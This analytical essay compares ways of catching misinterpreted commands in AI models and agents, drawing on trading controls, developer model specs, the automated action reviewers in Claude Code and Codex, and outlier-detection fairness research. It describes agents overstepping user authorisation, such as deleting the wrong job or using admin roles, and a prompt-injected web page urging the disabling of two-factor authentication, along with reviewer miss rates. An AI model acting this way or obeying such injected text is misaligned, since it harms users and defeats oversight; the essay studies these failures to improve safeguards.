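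Citigroup's controls blocked about $255 billion of the basket outright. A pop-up listed more than 700 warnings, but only the first few lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the whole list without reading it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells large orders in portions through the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, before the trader cancelled the order.

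The error was easy to detect, since any sensible baseline would flag a sale of $444 billion. The trader received correct warnings but dismissed them. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the entire basket.

A block is the better choice for orders that practically nobody places on purpose, because it works even if nobody is paying attention and will stop almost no legitimate orders. A warning makes more sense for a basket of $200 million, which might be too large for one trader and a normal day's work for another, because a mistaken warning does little harm. But a warning works only if somebody reads it. It should probably be a single line with the total value, because seven hundred separate warnings hide the only number that would have revealed the mistake.

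Citigroup's case also shows that the instruction-match check can miss a user's own mistake. The check would have missed the trader's error because the order system did exactly what the trader had typed. Catching it required comparing the order with what people normally sell, or with a fixed limit.

### The developers' rules for interpreting requests

AI developers have mostly tried to prevent misinterpretation by telling their models how to work out what a person wants. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic tells its model Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but Anthropic also counts needless questions on simple tasks as a failing.

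The document includes an exercise that resembles a population baseline, in which Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message and considers which response would be best for all of them. Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can explain which chemicals not to mix. Claude should decline a request that could lead to severe enough harm, even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

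This exercise concerns harm. It uses the probability of each purpose given the message, regardless of how many people send it, whereas a typicality check uses the frequency of the command, *p*(*c*).

Anthropic doesn't apply the exercise to misheard commands, but it would suit them rather well. With the invented figures from earlier, about 670 of 1,000 people whose request was heard as the seven-hour egg timer wanted something else, compared with about two in 1,000 for the equally rare greenhouse command. Applying the exercise requires knowing the proportions or guessing them well.

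OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more weight on the consequences of a wrong guess. It tells the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions where appropriate. If a user says "clean up my desktop", the model could move some icons or delete all the files, depending on how it interprets the request. The model should also ask before taking an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not".

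Sometimes the model can make a mistake less harmful rather than less likely. If a user wants to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI suggests that the model offer to archive them instead, so the user can get them back. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same thinking to agents, which have to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects.

In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells the model to assume by default that a person's goals are similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". This assumption is meant to avoid trivial questions. OpenAI does not tell the model to treat a request's rarity as a reason to question it.

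One of the examples does depend on what is normal. A user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company web page, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions for staff to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask, partly because an IT department would not normally want this. This judgement relies on general knowledge, without frequency data, and concerns what is typical for IT departments rather than users.

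Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude.

### Automatic reviewers in coding and browser agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have added a second model to their coding agents. It reviews risky actions before they happen, so the agent isn't alone in deciding whether to ask the user.

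Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. The classifier reviews most other actions, including web requests and shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the content the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

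The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside the company. It also checks whether the user authorised the specific action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. It tests actions for harm and for a match with the user's instructions, but does not measure how often people make such requests.

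The review has two stages. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on ordinary actions by its staff, on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real oversteps missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
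|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

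If only one action in 1,000 were an overstep, 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct flags and 40 false ones. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by returning the refusal to the agent instead of interrupting the user. The agent then tries to find a safer way to do the task. The system turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic also tried a version that was given only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A typicality check has the same weakness, because it doesn't use what the particular user said. The experiment is only indirect evidence against typicality checks, because it didn't involve how often users make a request.

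*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do, and the reviewer judges requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 reach the reviewer, which approves 713. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the other seven and asks the user about the remaining three.

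The Codex reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it, so it too relies on an instruction-match check. It refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped, and approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 per cent are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them.

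OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer's only job as deciding whether a specific action should run. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer usually also sees the agent's progress updates and the results of its earlier actions, according to OpenAI. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but an attacker's text may also reach it. In tests with deliberate attacks, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have left to the user.

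Attacks of this kind, called prompt injections, are a particular danger for agents that use a browser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against agents with browser tools. None succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded with Codex's reviewer on and 19.03 per cent in Codex's unrestricted mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models without the reviewer, so the tests show little about how much the reviewer adds. They also left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

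In another exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. When Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the circumstances, such as whether a code repository was public or private, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Such details matter because programmers often upload code, and only the destination shows whether an upload is routine or a leak.

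### Approving without reading

Before these reviewers existed, the agents asked users for permission, and users nearly always gave it. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. High approval alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read some things closely, although they may also reject plans as a matter of taste.

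In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught just six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have blocked only 943. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

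The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own files. People whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is large, and the decline during a session fits the concern that people learn to say yes when they are asked often.

Inattention this severe raises the threshold for asking. In the earlier example, where a wrong act is a hundred times as bad as a question, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent if people catch 13.6 per cent of mistakes, and to 20 per cent if they catch 5 per cent. A typicality check with many false alarms can therefore make its own later questions less effective, because people pay less attention after each needless one.

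Some users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users let Codex run any command that began with "python", a rule that permits almost anything.

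Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

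Anthropic reserves its firmest blocks for a few actions. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside, even at the user's request. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, but that takes a deliberate step, whereas Citigroup's trader could dismiss a window. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that combines blocks and warnings. Codex can connect to expected destinations, can't connect to unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Of the rules for these agents, the one on unfamiliar destinations comes closest to a typicality check, but it compares a destination with the company's policy, not with counts of what users request.

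### What is usual and what the user asked for

None of the agent reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI describe tests whether a typical user would request the action. The underlying models probably learned something about what is usual from their training, but the reviewers' instructions are about authorisation and harm.

Hospitals chose a different check because doctors enter orders directly, so there is no separate instruction to compare an order with. An agent turns a request into many actions of its own, and comparing those actions with the request can reveal where it went wrong. When a user at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that the reviewer caught the mismatch. A check based on how often such actions are requested might have missed it, since administrators assign such roles all the time.

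An instruction-match check also lets people do unusual things. For example, a researcher might clearly instruct an agent to delete 40,000 named simulation files. A typicality check might flag that request every time because it is rare.

An instruction-match check can fail if its record of the instruction is wrong. Anthropic encountered this problem in handovers between agents. The first agent's order replaces the user's message, so the second agent's actions look fully authorised even if the user never wanted them. Anthropic therefore added a review at the moment of handover. A misheard transcript causes the same problem in a voice assistant, as in the hall lights example.

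Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found far more errors than Anthropic had. Population data could help with such requests. If nearly everyone who says "clean up old branches" wants to delete only the copies on their own computer, an agent about to delete the shared ones has a good reason to ask first.

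Population data are most useful for details a person supplies directly, such as an amount, a dose, a duration or a recipient. An agent that trades shares would need to compare each order both with the user's instruction, which could catch the agent selling the wrong shares, and with ordinary sales, which could catch a trader typing 58 million in the wrong field.

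## Who is wrongly flagged when rarity counts as a warning

A typicality check that flags 5 per cent of correct interpretations across all users will flag a much higher share for someone with an unusual life, even if the assistant understands all of their requests. People who mostly ask for common things will seldom notice the check.

A request can be rare for many reasons other than a mistake. A wheelchair user may ask the assistant to open doors that most people push open by hand. A nurse who works nights may want the blinds down at nine in the morning, and a payroll clerk may email a file with 400 people's salaries. Speakers of a small language contribute few requests to the baseline, so anything they request more often than other users do looks rare. Anyone's requests can also be unusual for a week, for example when they have to cancel forty subscriptions after a death in the family.

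### What the average hides

Suppose 98 per cent of an assistant's users have 4.5 per cent of their correct requests flagged, while the other 2 per cent have 30 per cent flagged. If everyone makes the same number of requests, 10,000 correct ones divide like this:

| Users | Correct requests | False alarms | Rate | False alarms at ten correct requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% with mostly common requests | 9,800 | 441 | 4.5% | About 3 a week |
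| 2% with unusual requests | 200 | 60 | 30% | 21 a week |
| All users | 10,000 | 501 | 5% | 3.5 a week |

An operator who looks only at the bottom row sees that the check meets its 5 per cent target. The gap between the groups is more than six to one, but closing it would lower the overall rate only from 5 to 4.5 per cent, so an operator who judges by the average has little reason to try.

A flag is also weaker evidence of a mistake for the smaller group. If 2 per cent of interpretations are wrong in both groups and the check catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, about 21 per cent of flags are correct for the larger group and only 4 per cent for the smaller one.

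The check may also catch fewer of the interpreter's mistakes for the smaller group. When an interpreter misreads a rare request, it often produces a common command, which the check lets through. Suppose the interpreter gets 10 per cent of this group's requests wrong, and the check flags 20 per cent of the wrong interpretations and 30 per cent of the correct ones. Then 7 per cent of the flagged commands are wrong, compared with 11 per cent of the unflagged ones. These users would mainly answer questions about requests that had been interpreted correctly, and most of the mistakes would still go through.

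### How assistants handle uncommon requests

Some evidence suggests that interpreters shift requests towards common interpretations. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for Amazon's Alexa to learn from signs of dissatisfaction, such as a user interrupting it or rephrasing a request. If the rephrased request works, the software treats the interpretation of that request as the right one for the original too. A model trained on such corrections can then change which interpretation Alexa ranks first.

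One user was trying out free content of a particular media type and said "Play Wings of Fire". The existing system looked for the title in that media type and replied that it had no free content for that title. The new model picked a different media type, which counted as a worse interpretation in the evaluation. Park and colleagues suspect that similar requests usually concern a more dominant media type, and that the model had learned to favour it too strongly. The user never saw the new model's choice, because the model was only processing copies of live requests.

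The new model agreed with the old one more than 99 per cent of the time and was, on balance, an improvement. In a sample of 2,000 requests on which they differed, annotators preferred the new interpretation 367 times and the old one 196 times, and most of the rest were ties. The published results are broken down by subject area, so they don't show whether the 196 losses were mostly rare requests. But the method concentrates on failures that affect many users, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is harder to use for rare requests because there is so little of it.

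*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, a month-long study in older adults' homes, found that 632 of 2,552 exchanges with Alexa went wrong, or about 25 per cent. Among uncommon requests, 8 of 10 for television channels failed, as did 2 of 3 for poems. These samples are so small that the true failure rate for television requests could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, and the figure for poems is hardly informative.

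The questions people asked are better evidence. Alexa failed on 28 of the 98 questions about entertainment (29 per cent), the most frequent kind, and on about 47 per cent of the other 316. But only one of the nine travel questions failed, while reminders, which were among the most common requests, failed more than a third of the time. Many of the reminder failures involved unexpected wording. For example, people said "Thank you" or "I got it" to stop a ringing reminder, and Alexa didn't recognise this as a command.

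Newer interpreters may do better. The researchers also offered a version of Alexa connected to ChatGPT, which succeeded in 44 of 64 exchanges (69 per cent), compared with 57 per cent of questions to Alexa alone. Only four households tried the ChatGPT version.

Language models can also force an unusual request into a familiar form. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* reports a test of 175 written commands on an interface that could perform fifteen actions. The interface handled all 120 standard commands correctly and 44 of 49 harder ones. Occasionally it turned an oddly phrased command into the nearest available action. The last six commands asked for analyses it couldn't do, such as finding cycles in a network. It should have asked for clarification each time, but for three of them it made up an action. It also asked for clarification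 of a clear request, "which student has the most friends".

These studies show how a system that favors familiar interpretations can fail people who want something else. Like the Amazon researchers, those who studied older adults link failures to rarity, taking the high failure rates as a sign that Alexa handles uncommon requests badly. But there are other possible causes: Alexa may have failed at television channels because the feature worked badly for everyone, and the network interface was limited by its list of actions. None of the studies ran a typicality check, so they provide evidence about the risk of such a check but can't show how many correct requests it would flag.

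### Minority groups in outlier detection

Researchers have measured unequal flagging in outlier detection, the general name for methods that pick out unusual cases in data such as payments or social media posts. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that mainstream behaviour tends to be the majority's behaviour, so these methods may flag minorities more often. Hiding people's ethnicity or religion from the software doesn't solve the problem, because other details in the data are correlated with them. Similarly, a typicality check can flag commands that a user needs because of a disability, even without any information about the disability.

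Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, measured the effect on 3,982 tweets, treating abusive tweets as the outliers to be found. They used a language model to predict each tweet's dialect and selected one tweet in African-American dialect for every four in mainstream dialect, with 5 per cent abusive in both groups. An ordinary outlier detector flagged 5 per cent of all tweets, matching the share that were abusive, but it flagged 3.7 per cent of those in mainstream dialect and 10.2 per cent of those in African-American dialect. The gaps were smaller in two other datasets. The detector flagged 4.5 per cent of credit-card customers over 25 and 6.4 per cent of younger ones, and in census data it flagged 3.6 per cent of men and 4.3 per cent of women.

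Whether a small group is flagged more often depends on the detection method. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups with the same share of true outliers and then removed more and more people from one of them. One method, isolation forest, makes random cuts through the data and treats a point as unusual if a few cuts separate it from the rest. It flagged the shrinking group increasingly often, since points in a thinly populated region are easy to separate. Another method, local outlier factor, compares each point only with its nearest neighbours. It flagged the shrinking group less often and raised more false alarms in the larger group.

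A single threshold on how common a command is among all users resembles isolation forest in this respect. Comparing an egg timer only with other egg timers is closer to local outlier factor, and should wrongly flag fewer people who use an unusual feature in an ordinary way. But when Ding and colleagues scattered the disadvantaged group into many small subgroups, local outlier factor flagged those subgroups heavily and eventually stopped flagging anyone in the other group. A typicality check might also heavily flag people who are unusual in several ways at once, such as a blind Welsh speaker who works nights.

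More data won't necessarily help. Ding and colleagues argue that natural differences between groups can produce the same unfairness as faulty data if the method's assumptions don't suit those differences. For example, even a perfectly accurate baseline would show that few people ask an assistant to open doors.

### Names marked as errors

Spelling checkers are a rare case where outsiders measured the false alarms and the company then reduced them. A British campaign, I Am Not A Typo, checked every name given to at least three children in England and Wales in 2021 against Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary. The dictionary marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names (41 per cent) as possible errors, according to Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*. Many of the marked names were of African, Asian or Eastern European origin, and others were popular Irish,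 Scottish and Welsh names. The campaign's figure for Northern Ireland was 42 per cent (1,430 of 3,367 names), according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect filters* (2024).

These are percentages of names, not children, so a name given to three babies counts as much as one given to three thousand. The share of children affected was probably much lower, since the dictionary flagged only seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names and six of the top 100 boys' names, according to Cambrian News. The problem seems widespread among adults. In a survey for the campaign, 41 per cent said software had changed their name or marked it as wrong (MadTech, 2025).

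Rarity can't explain every wrongly flagged name. The dictionary flagged Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which only 36 babies received in the same period. The comparison is slightly unfair because many older people are named Nigel, but a name with more than two thousand recent births is hardly obscure. A typicality check with an outdated baseline would make similar mistakes, and its users couldn't easily tell that the baseline was the cause.

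MadeForMums reports that Microsoft's dictionary flagged 43 per cent of names for children born in 2023. Microsoft later revised it using official birth records, adding hundreds of names and improving the software's ability to recognise likely names that weren't on the list. Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)* reports that the software flagged only 2 per cent of names when the campaign repeated its test, so most of the false alarms had been avoidable.

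The test left out names that only one or two children received, so its results don't cover the rarest names. A baseline built from usage logs has a similar gap when privacy rules delete rare requests. For commands, designers can avoid the problem by ignoring how common each name is. "Call Fiadh" should count as a call to a saved contact, which is a very ordinary request.

### From a question to a silent replacement

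A red line under a name leaves the name as it is, but autocorrect may change it. Cathal Wogan, who speaks for the campaign, complains in The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024) that phones tend to turn his first name into "Cathedral" or "Catholic". The harm from a false alarm on a command also depends on how the assistant responds to it. Suppose someone whose illness makes them feel cold asks for a bedroom temperature of 27 degrees at three in the morning:

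| Response to the flag | Result | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | The heating comes on a few seconds late | Say yes |
| Send the request to someone for review | The heating comes on much later, and another person learns about the request | Wait, and perhaps explain |
| Refuse | The room stays cold | Find another way to turn up the heating |
| Silently substitute a more common temperature | The heating goes to 17 degrees | Notice the error and start again |

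Silently replacing the command is usually the worst response because the user may not discover it for hours. It also adds a false request for 17 degrees to the log, which makes 27 look rarer at the next baseline update. A refusal is easier to notice, but it can do just as much harm to a person who can't get out of bed to reach the thermostat.

Flagging something as a possible mistake can hurt the person even if it changes nothing. Microsoft has acknowledged that labelling someone's name a mistake can be "profoundly invalidating". Being asked whether you really want 27 degrees is less personal, but it may not feel that way to someone who is asked every night.

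### How well the remedies work

False alarms generally waste little time, since each question takes only a few seconds. The voice interface for network analysis took about 2.7 seconds to respond, and participants found the delay acceptable. If a question and its answer take six seconds, 21 needless questions a week add up to about two minutes.

The effect on people's attention may matter more. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands once they had answered 50 requests. Someone with 21 false alarms a week reaches 50 in less than three weeks, while someone with three a week takes about four months. That decline happened within single sessions, so it may be weaker when the requests are spread over weeks. If it still occurs, the people with the most false alarms will also be the most likely to miss a dangerous command when one is flagged.

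Answering is harder for some people because an assistant that struggles with their speech may mishear the answer too. In the older adults' homes, repeated attempts often failed, and 186 of 346 problems were never resolved, counting retries as part of the same problem. Problems were more likely to be resolved when Alexa asked for the missing information, but it did so in only 29 of the 632 failed exchanges. So a good question can help people with unusual requests, especially if the alternative is a wrong guess. Park and colleagues likewise suggest asking about truly ambiguous requests instead of trying to correct them.

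Flagging only commands that could do real damage would sharply cut the number of questions. If one request in ten could do such damage and the false-alarm rates stay the same, the smaller group's false alarms would drop from 21 a week to about two, and the larger group's from three a week to one every three weeks. The gap would still be more than six to one. It could widen, because some people's unusual requests are mostly consequential, such as unlocking the door for a carer or sending a large share of their wages to relatives abroad.

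Assistants could also remember confirmations, so that a person who asks for 27 degrees every night would answer once instead of 365 times a year. This is the most useful remedy for people who repeat the same unusual requests, and learning more of a user's habits would extend it. It doesn't help the person cancelling the forty subscriptions after a death, since each cancellation happens only once. A careless "yes" could also permanently allow a mistake. The assistant should therefore remember the details along with the command, so that permission to pay a carer £300 doesn't cover a payment of £3,000 or a new account number, and let the permission expire.

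To find out which users the check is failing, an operator has to measure false alarms by group, and a random sample of all requests is a poor way to do it. In the invented example, only about 20 of 1,000 correct requests would come from the smaller group. If the check flagged six of them, the group's true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 52 per cent. A separate sample of 400 correct requests from that group, with the same share flagged, would narrow the range to about 26 to 35 per cent.

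Operators often don't know who belongs to such a group, and asking about disabilities or ethnicity creates a privacy problem. They could recruit volunteers or compare users by language and accessibility settings. They could also compare false alarms across individual users, which requires no data on personal characteristics. If a few people confirm nearly every flagged command for months, the check is probably wrong about them, though some may be saying yes without reading.

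An operator that finds a gap between groups' flag rates could try to equalise them. Shekhar and colleagues built a detector that does this during training, while trying to preserve the original detector's ranking of cases within each group. It doesn't need to know a person's group to make a decision, which matters because using that information is unlawful in some settings. On the census data, it brought the rates to 5.0 and 5.1 per cent. On the credit data, it left a gap of 4.7 to 6.6 per cent. Ding and colleagues found that the detector worked well when one group was much smaller than the other, but still produced more false alarms for a group made up of many small subgroups.

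Equal flag rates are an incomplete goal. Shekhar and colleagues point out that a detector could achieve them by flagging people at random. And if an assistant misunderstands one group more often, that group may need more questions, as long as they concern commands the assistant got wrong. An operator should compare groups on both the share of correctly interpreted requests flagged and the share of mistakes caught, since a check can look good on either measure alone and still serve a group badly.

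### Urgent and unusual requests

A typicality check would probably flag the command "unlock the front door and turn on all the lights" at three in the morning, because hardly anyone asks for this at that hour. The voice may have come from a film on television, but it may also belong to someone lying on the floor with chest pain, waiting for an ambulance.

The rule for when to ask can count the harm from delay as part of the harm from asking. If a wrong act is a hundred times as bad as a question, the assistant should normally ask when the chance that it has misread the command is above 1 per cent. If one flagged command in a hundred is urgent, and delaying it does as much harm as 500 questions, asking becomes six times as harmful on average and the threshold rises to 6 per cent. In the invented example, only 4 per cent of the smaller group's flags were correct, which is below the new threshold,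 so the assistant should stop questioning those users about such commands.

That calculation still treats the emergency like every other flagged command, and it would be better to design for emergencies directly. The assistant can turn on the lights at once, since a mistake would do little harm, and ask only about the door. A household where someone is seriously ill could decide in advance that the door should unlock without a question, with an alert to a relative and an automatic relock after a few minutes. That would slightly increase the risk of a stranger getting in, and the household should decide whether to accept it. Calls to the emergency services should skip the typicality check, because they are rare for almost everyone and an accidental call does far less harm than a blocked one.

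Urgent payments are harder to exempt from the check, because fraudsters also tell their victims to hurry. If a bank's assistant skipped the check whenever a customer said a transfer was urgent, criminals would coach people to say so. The assistant should question a large payment to a new account even when the customer is in a rush, because the transfer may be impossible to reverse. But an automatic refusal on a Friday afternoon could make a customer lose a house purchase. The bank should have someone available to review the payment within minutes, and it should count the legitimate payments it delays as carefully as the frauds it stops.

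## Personalised checks compared with the population baseline

A request that is rare among users in general may be part of one person's daily routine, and a command that thousands of people give may be something this person would never want. The designer of a typicality check wants to know "would people ask for this?", while the designer of a personalised check wants to know "would this person?" The answers can combine in four ways:

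| Would people ask for this? | Would this person? | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Turn off the hall lights", as on most nights | Act |
| Yes | No | "Turn off all lights", from someone who normally asks only for the hall lights | Look for a similar-sounding request that the person often makes, and ask if there is one |
| No | Yes | "Heat the greenhouse to 31 degrees", from someone who says it every morning | Act |
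| No | No | "Set an egg timer for seven hours", for the first time | Ask, unless a mistake would be harmless |

A person's history can greatly change the odds that an interpreted command is wrong. In the earlier invented example, "turn off all lights" made up 4 per cent of correct requests and was wrong 3.9 per cent of the time. For a person who wants it in only 0.1 per cent of correct requests, the same calculation gives an error rate of 62 per cent. A typicality check passes the command in both cases.

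Population data are the better guide when someone makes a common request for the first time. A person who has just bought an electric car has never asked the assistant to charge one, but many other owners have.

### IBM's application for a personalised check

*Assessing Accuracy of an Input or Request Received by an Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, Keen and Rakshit, 2021), an IBM patent application, describes a voice assistant that tries to spot a person's mistakes as well as its own. It first identifies the speaker by voice, camera, nearby devices or account. It then looks for signs of error: a request that is "not normally asked from an individual", a change of tone (as in "oops, I meant..."), a quick reversal, a conflict with sensor readings, or a similar-sounding word that would change the meaning.

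The application illustrates that last sign with the same pair as the running example here, "all lights" and "hall lights". The assistant swaps in similar-sounding words, tests whether the altered command could run, and looks for it in the person's history. If someone has asked for the hall lights two hundred times and never for all the lights, it can suggest the hall lights. Sensors may also help, since turning off every light makes little sense while several people are home.

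In another example, a user often says "off" when he means "mute". The assistant learns that when the battery is above 25 per cent and he asks to turn off his phone, 95 per cent of the time he quickly restarts it and asks for mute. The next time, it asks whether he meant mute. Turning off a phone is a common request, and this man makes it often, so neither a typicality check nor a count of his past requests would flag it. The assistant can detect the mistake from how often he reverses the command. A record of these reversals also helps estimate *q*(*c*), the share of wrong interpretations that produce a given command.

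Reversals are an imperfect sign of error, however. Under the application's suggested rule, a request counts as an error if the user issues a correction or another request one to three seconds later. Someone who says "turn off the lights" and then "lock the door" hasn't corrected anything, so the assistant should count only commands that undo or replace the earlier one.

In the last example, a man asks for the "Kitchen" oven, which turns out to be the one in his summer house. He never turns on an oven in a house he isn't in, so the assistant asks him to confirm or doesn't carry out the command. That is a good result, but the danger of an oven running in an empty house seems a stronger reason for it than his habits. Relying on habit would also stop him from warming the summer house before he arrives, at least the first time he tried. Bender and colleagues give no test results, so it isn't known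 how often their assistant would catch a mistake or question a sensible request.

### Finding another person's commands

Computer security research provides measurements from Unix, an operating system controlled by typing short commands. An intruder who gets into someone's Unix account may give commands that its owner wouldn't. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users. They picked 50 users at random as targets and inserted commands from the other 20 into the targets' records.

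The researchers divided each target's record into 150 blocks of 100 commands. The first 50 blocks served as the target's history, and the other 100 were the test. An intruder had a 1 per cent chance of appearing after a clean block, and the same intruder then had an 80 per cent chance of staying for each following block. This produced 40 intrusions, and 21 of the 50 targets had none. The people running the detection methods didn't know how many intruders there were or where they appeared.

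One of the six methods, called uniqueness, combines a personal history with a population baseline. The score for a block of *n* commands is

(1/*n*) · Σ *w*(*c*) · (1 − *U*(*c*)/*U*),

where the sum runs over the commands in the block, *U* is the number of users and *U*(*c*) is the number who have *c* in their histories. If the person has never used *c*, *w*(*c*) is 1. If they have, *w*(*c*) is negative: it is minus the person's own share of *c*, divided by the sum of all users' shares of it. New commands therefore raise the score, especially if few people use them, and familiar ones lower it.

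Suppose 30 of the 100 commands in a block are new to the person, and the other 70 add nothing to the score. If nobody else uses the new commands, the score is 0.30, which is above the method's threshold of 0.2319. If 40 of the 50 users have them in their histories, the score is only 0.06 and the block passes. A command that only this person uses lowers the score by almost as much as an unknown one raises it. Almost half of the different commands in the histories had only one user, though together they made up just 3 per cent of use.

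Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, later tried a seventh method, naive Bayes, on the same data. It calculates how probable a block is given the person's own command frequencies, then how probable it is given those of the other 49 users, and flags the block if the first probability is too low relative to the second. The order of the commands makes no difference. The table shows the results for all seven:

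| Method | What it compares the block with | Intruders' blocks flagged | Owners' blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Own history and each command's popularity | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Own sequences and those of other users | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Own pairs of commands and frequencies across all users | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| IPAM | Own pairs of commands | 41.1% | 2.7% |
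| Sequence-match | Own runs of ten commands | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| Compression | Own history, by how much smaller the two become when compressed together | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Naive Bayes with updating | Own frequencies and those of other users | 61.5% | 1.3% |

Uniqueness flagged about 91 of the 231 intruders' blocks and about 67 of the 4,769 owners' blocks, so nearly three in five of its flags were correct. For naive Bayes, about seven in ten were correct. These shares would be much lower in a real computer system, where intruders are far rarer.

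The methods that use other people's commands generally did better than those that use only a personal history. IPAM, for example, detected about as many blocks as uniqueness but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. When Schonlau and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to compare the six methods at equal rates, uniqueness did best at false-alarm rates between 1 and 5 per cent. Below 0.5 per cent, IPAM and sequence-match did best.

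The seven methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of population data. A second experiment by Maxion and Townsend suggests that this value may be modest. They tested each user's profile against commands from all 49 other users, without using a profile of other users. Naive Bayes flagged 62.8 per cent of intruders' blocks and 4.6 per cent of owners' blocks. In the original test, the version that used both profiles, without updating, flagged 66.2 per cent of intruders' blocks and the same percentage of owners' blocks as in the second experiment. The two tests used different intruders, so part of that small gap may be chance.

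### Why an intruder is not a misunderstanding

In these experiments, every "wrong" command was one that another user had wanted. The closest equivalent for an assistant is overheard speech, such as a command from the next room, but a misheard or mistyped command usually resembles what its owner wanted. A mistake like the seven-hour egg timer wouldn't show up in the Unix records anyway, because the researchers protected users' privacy by collecting only the names of commands, without details such as the file they applied to.

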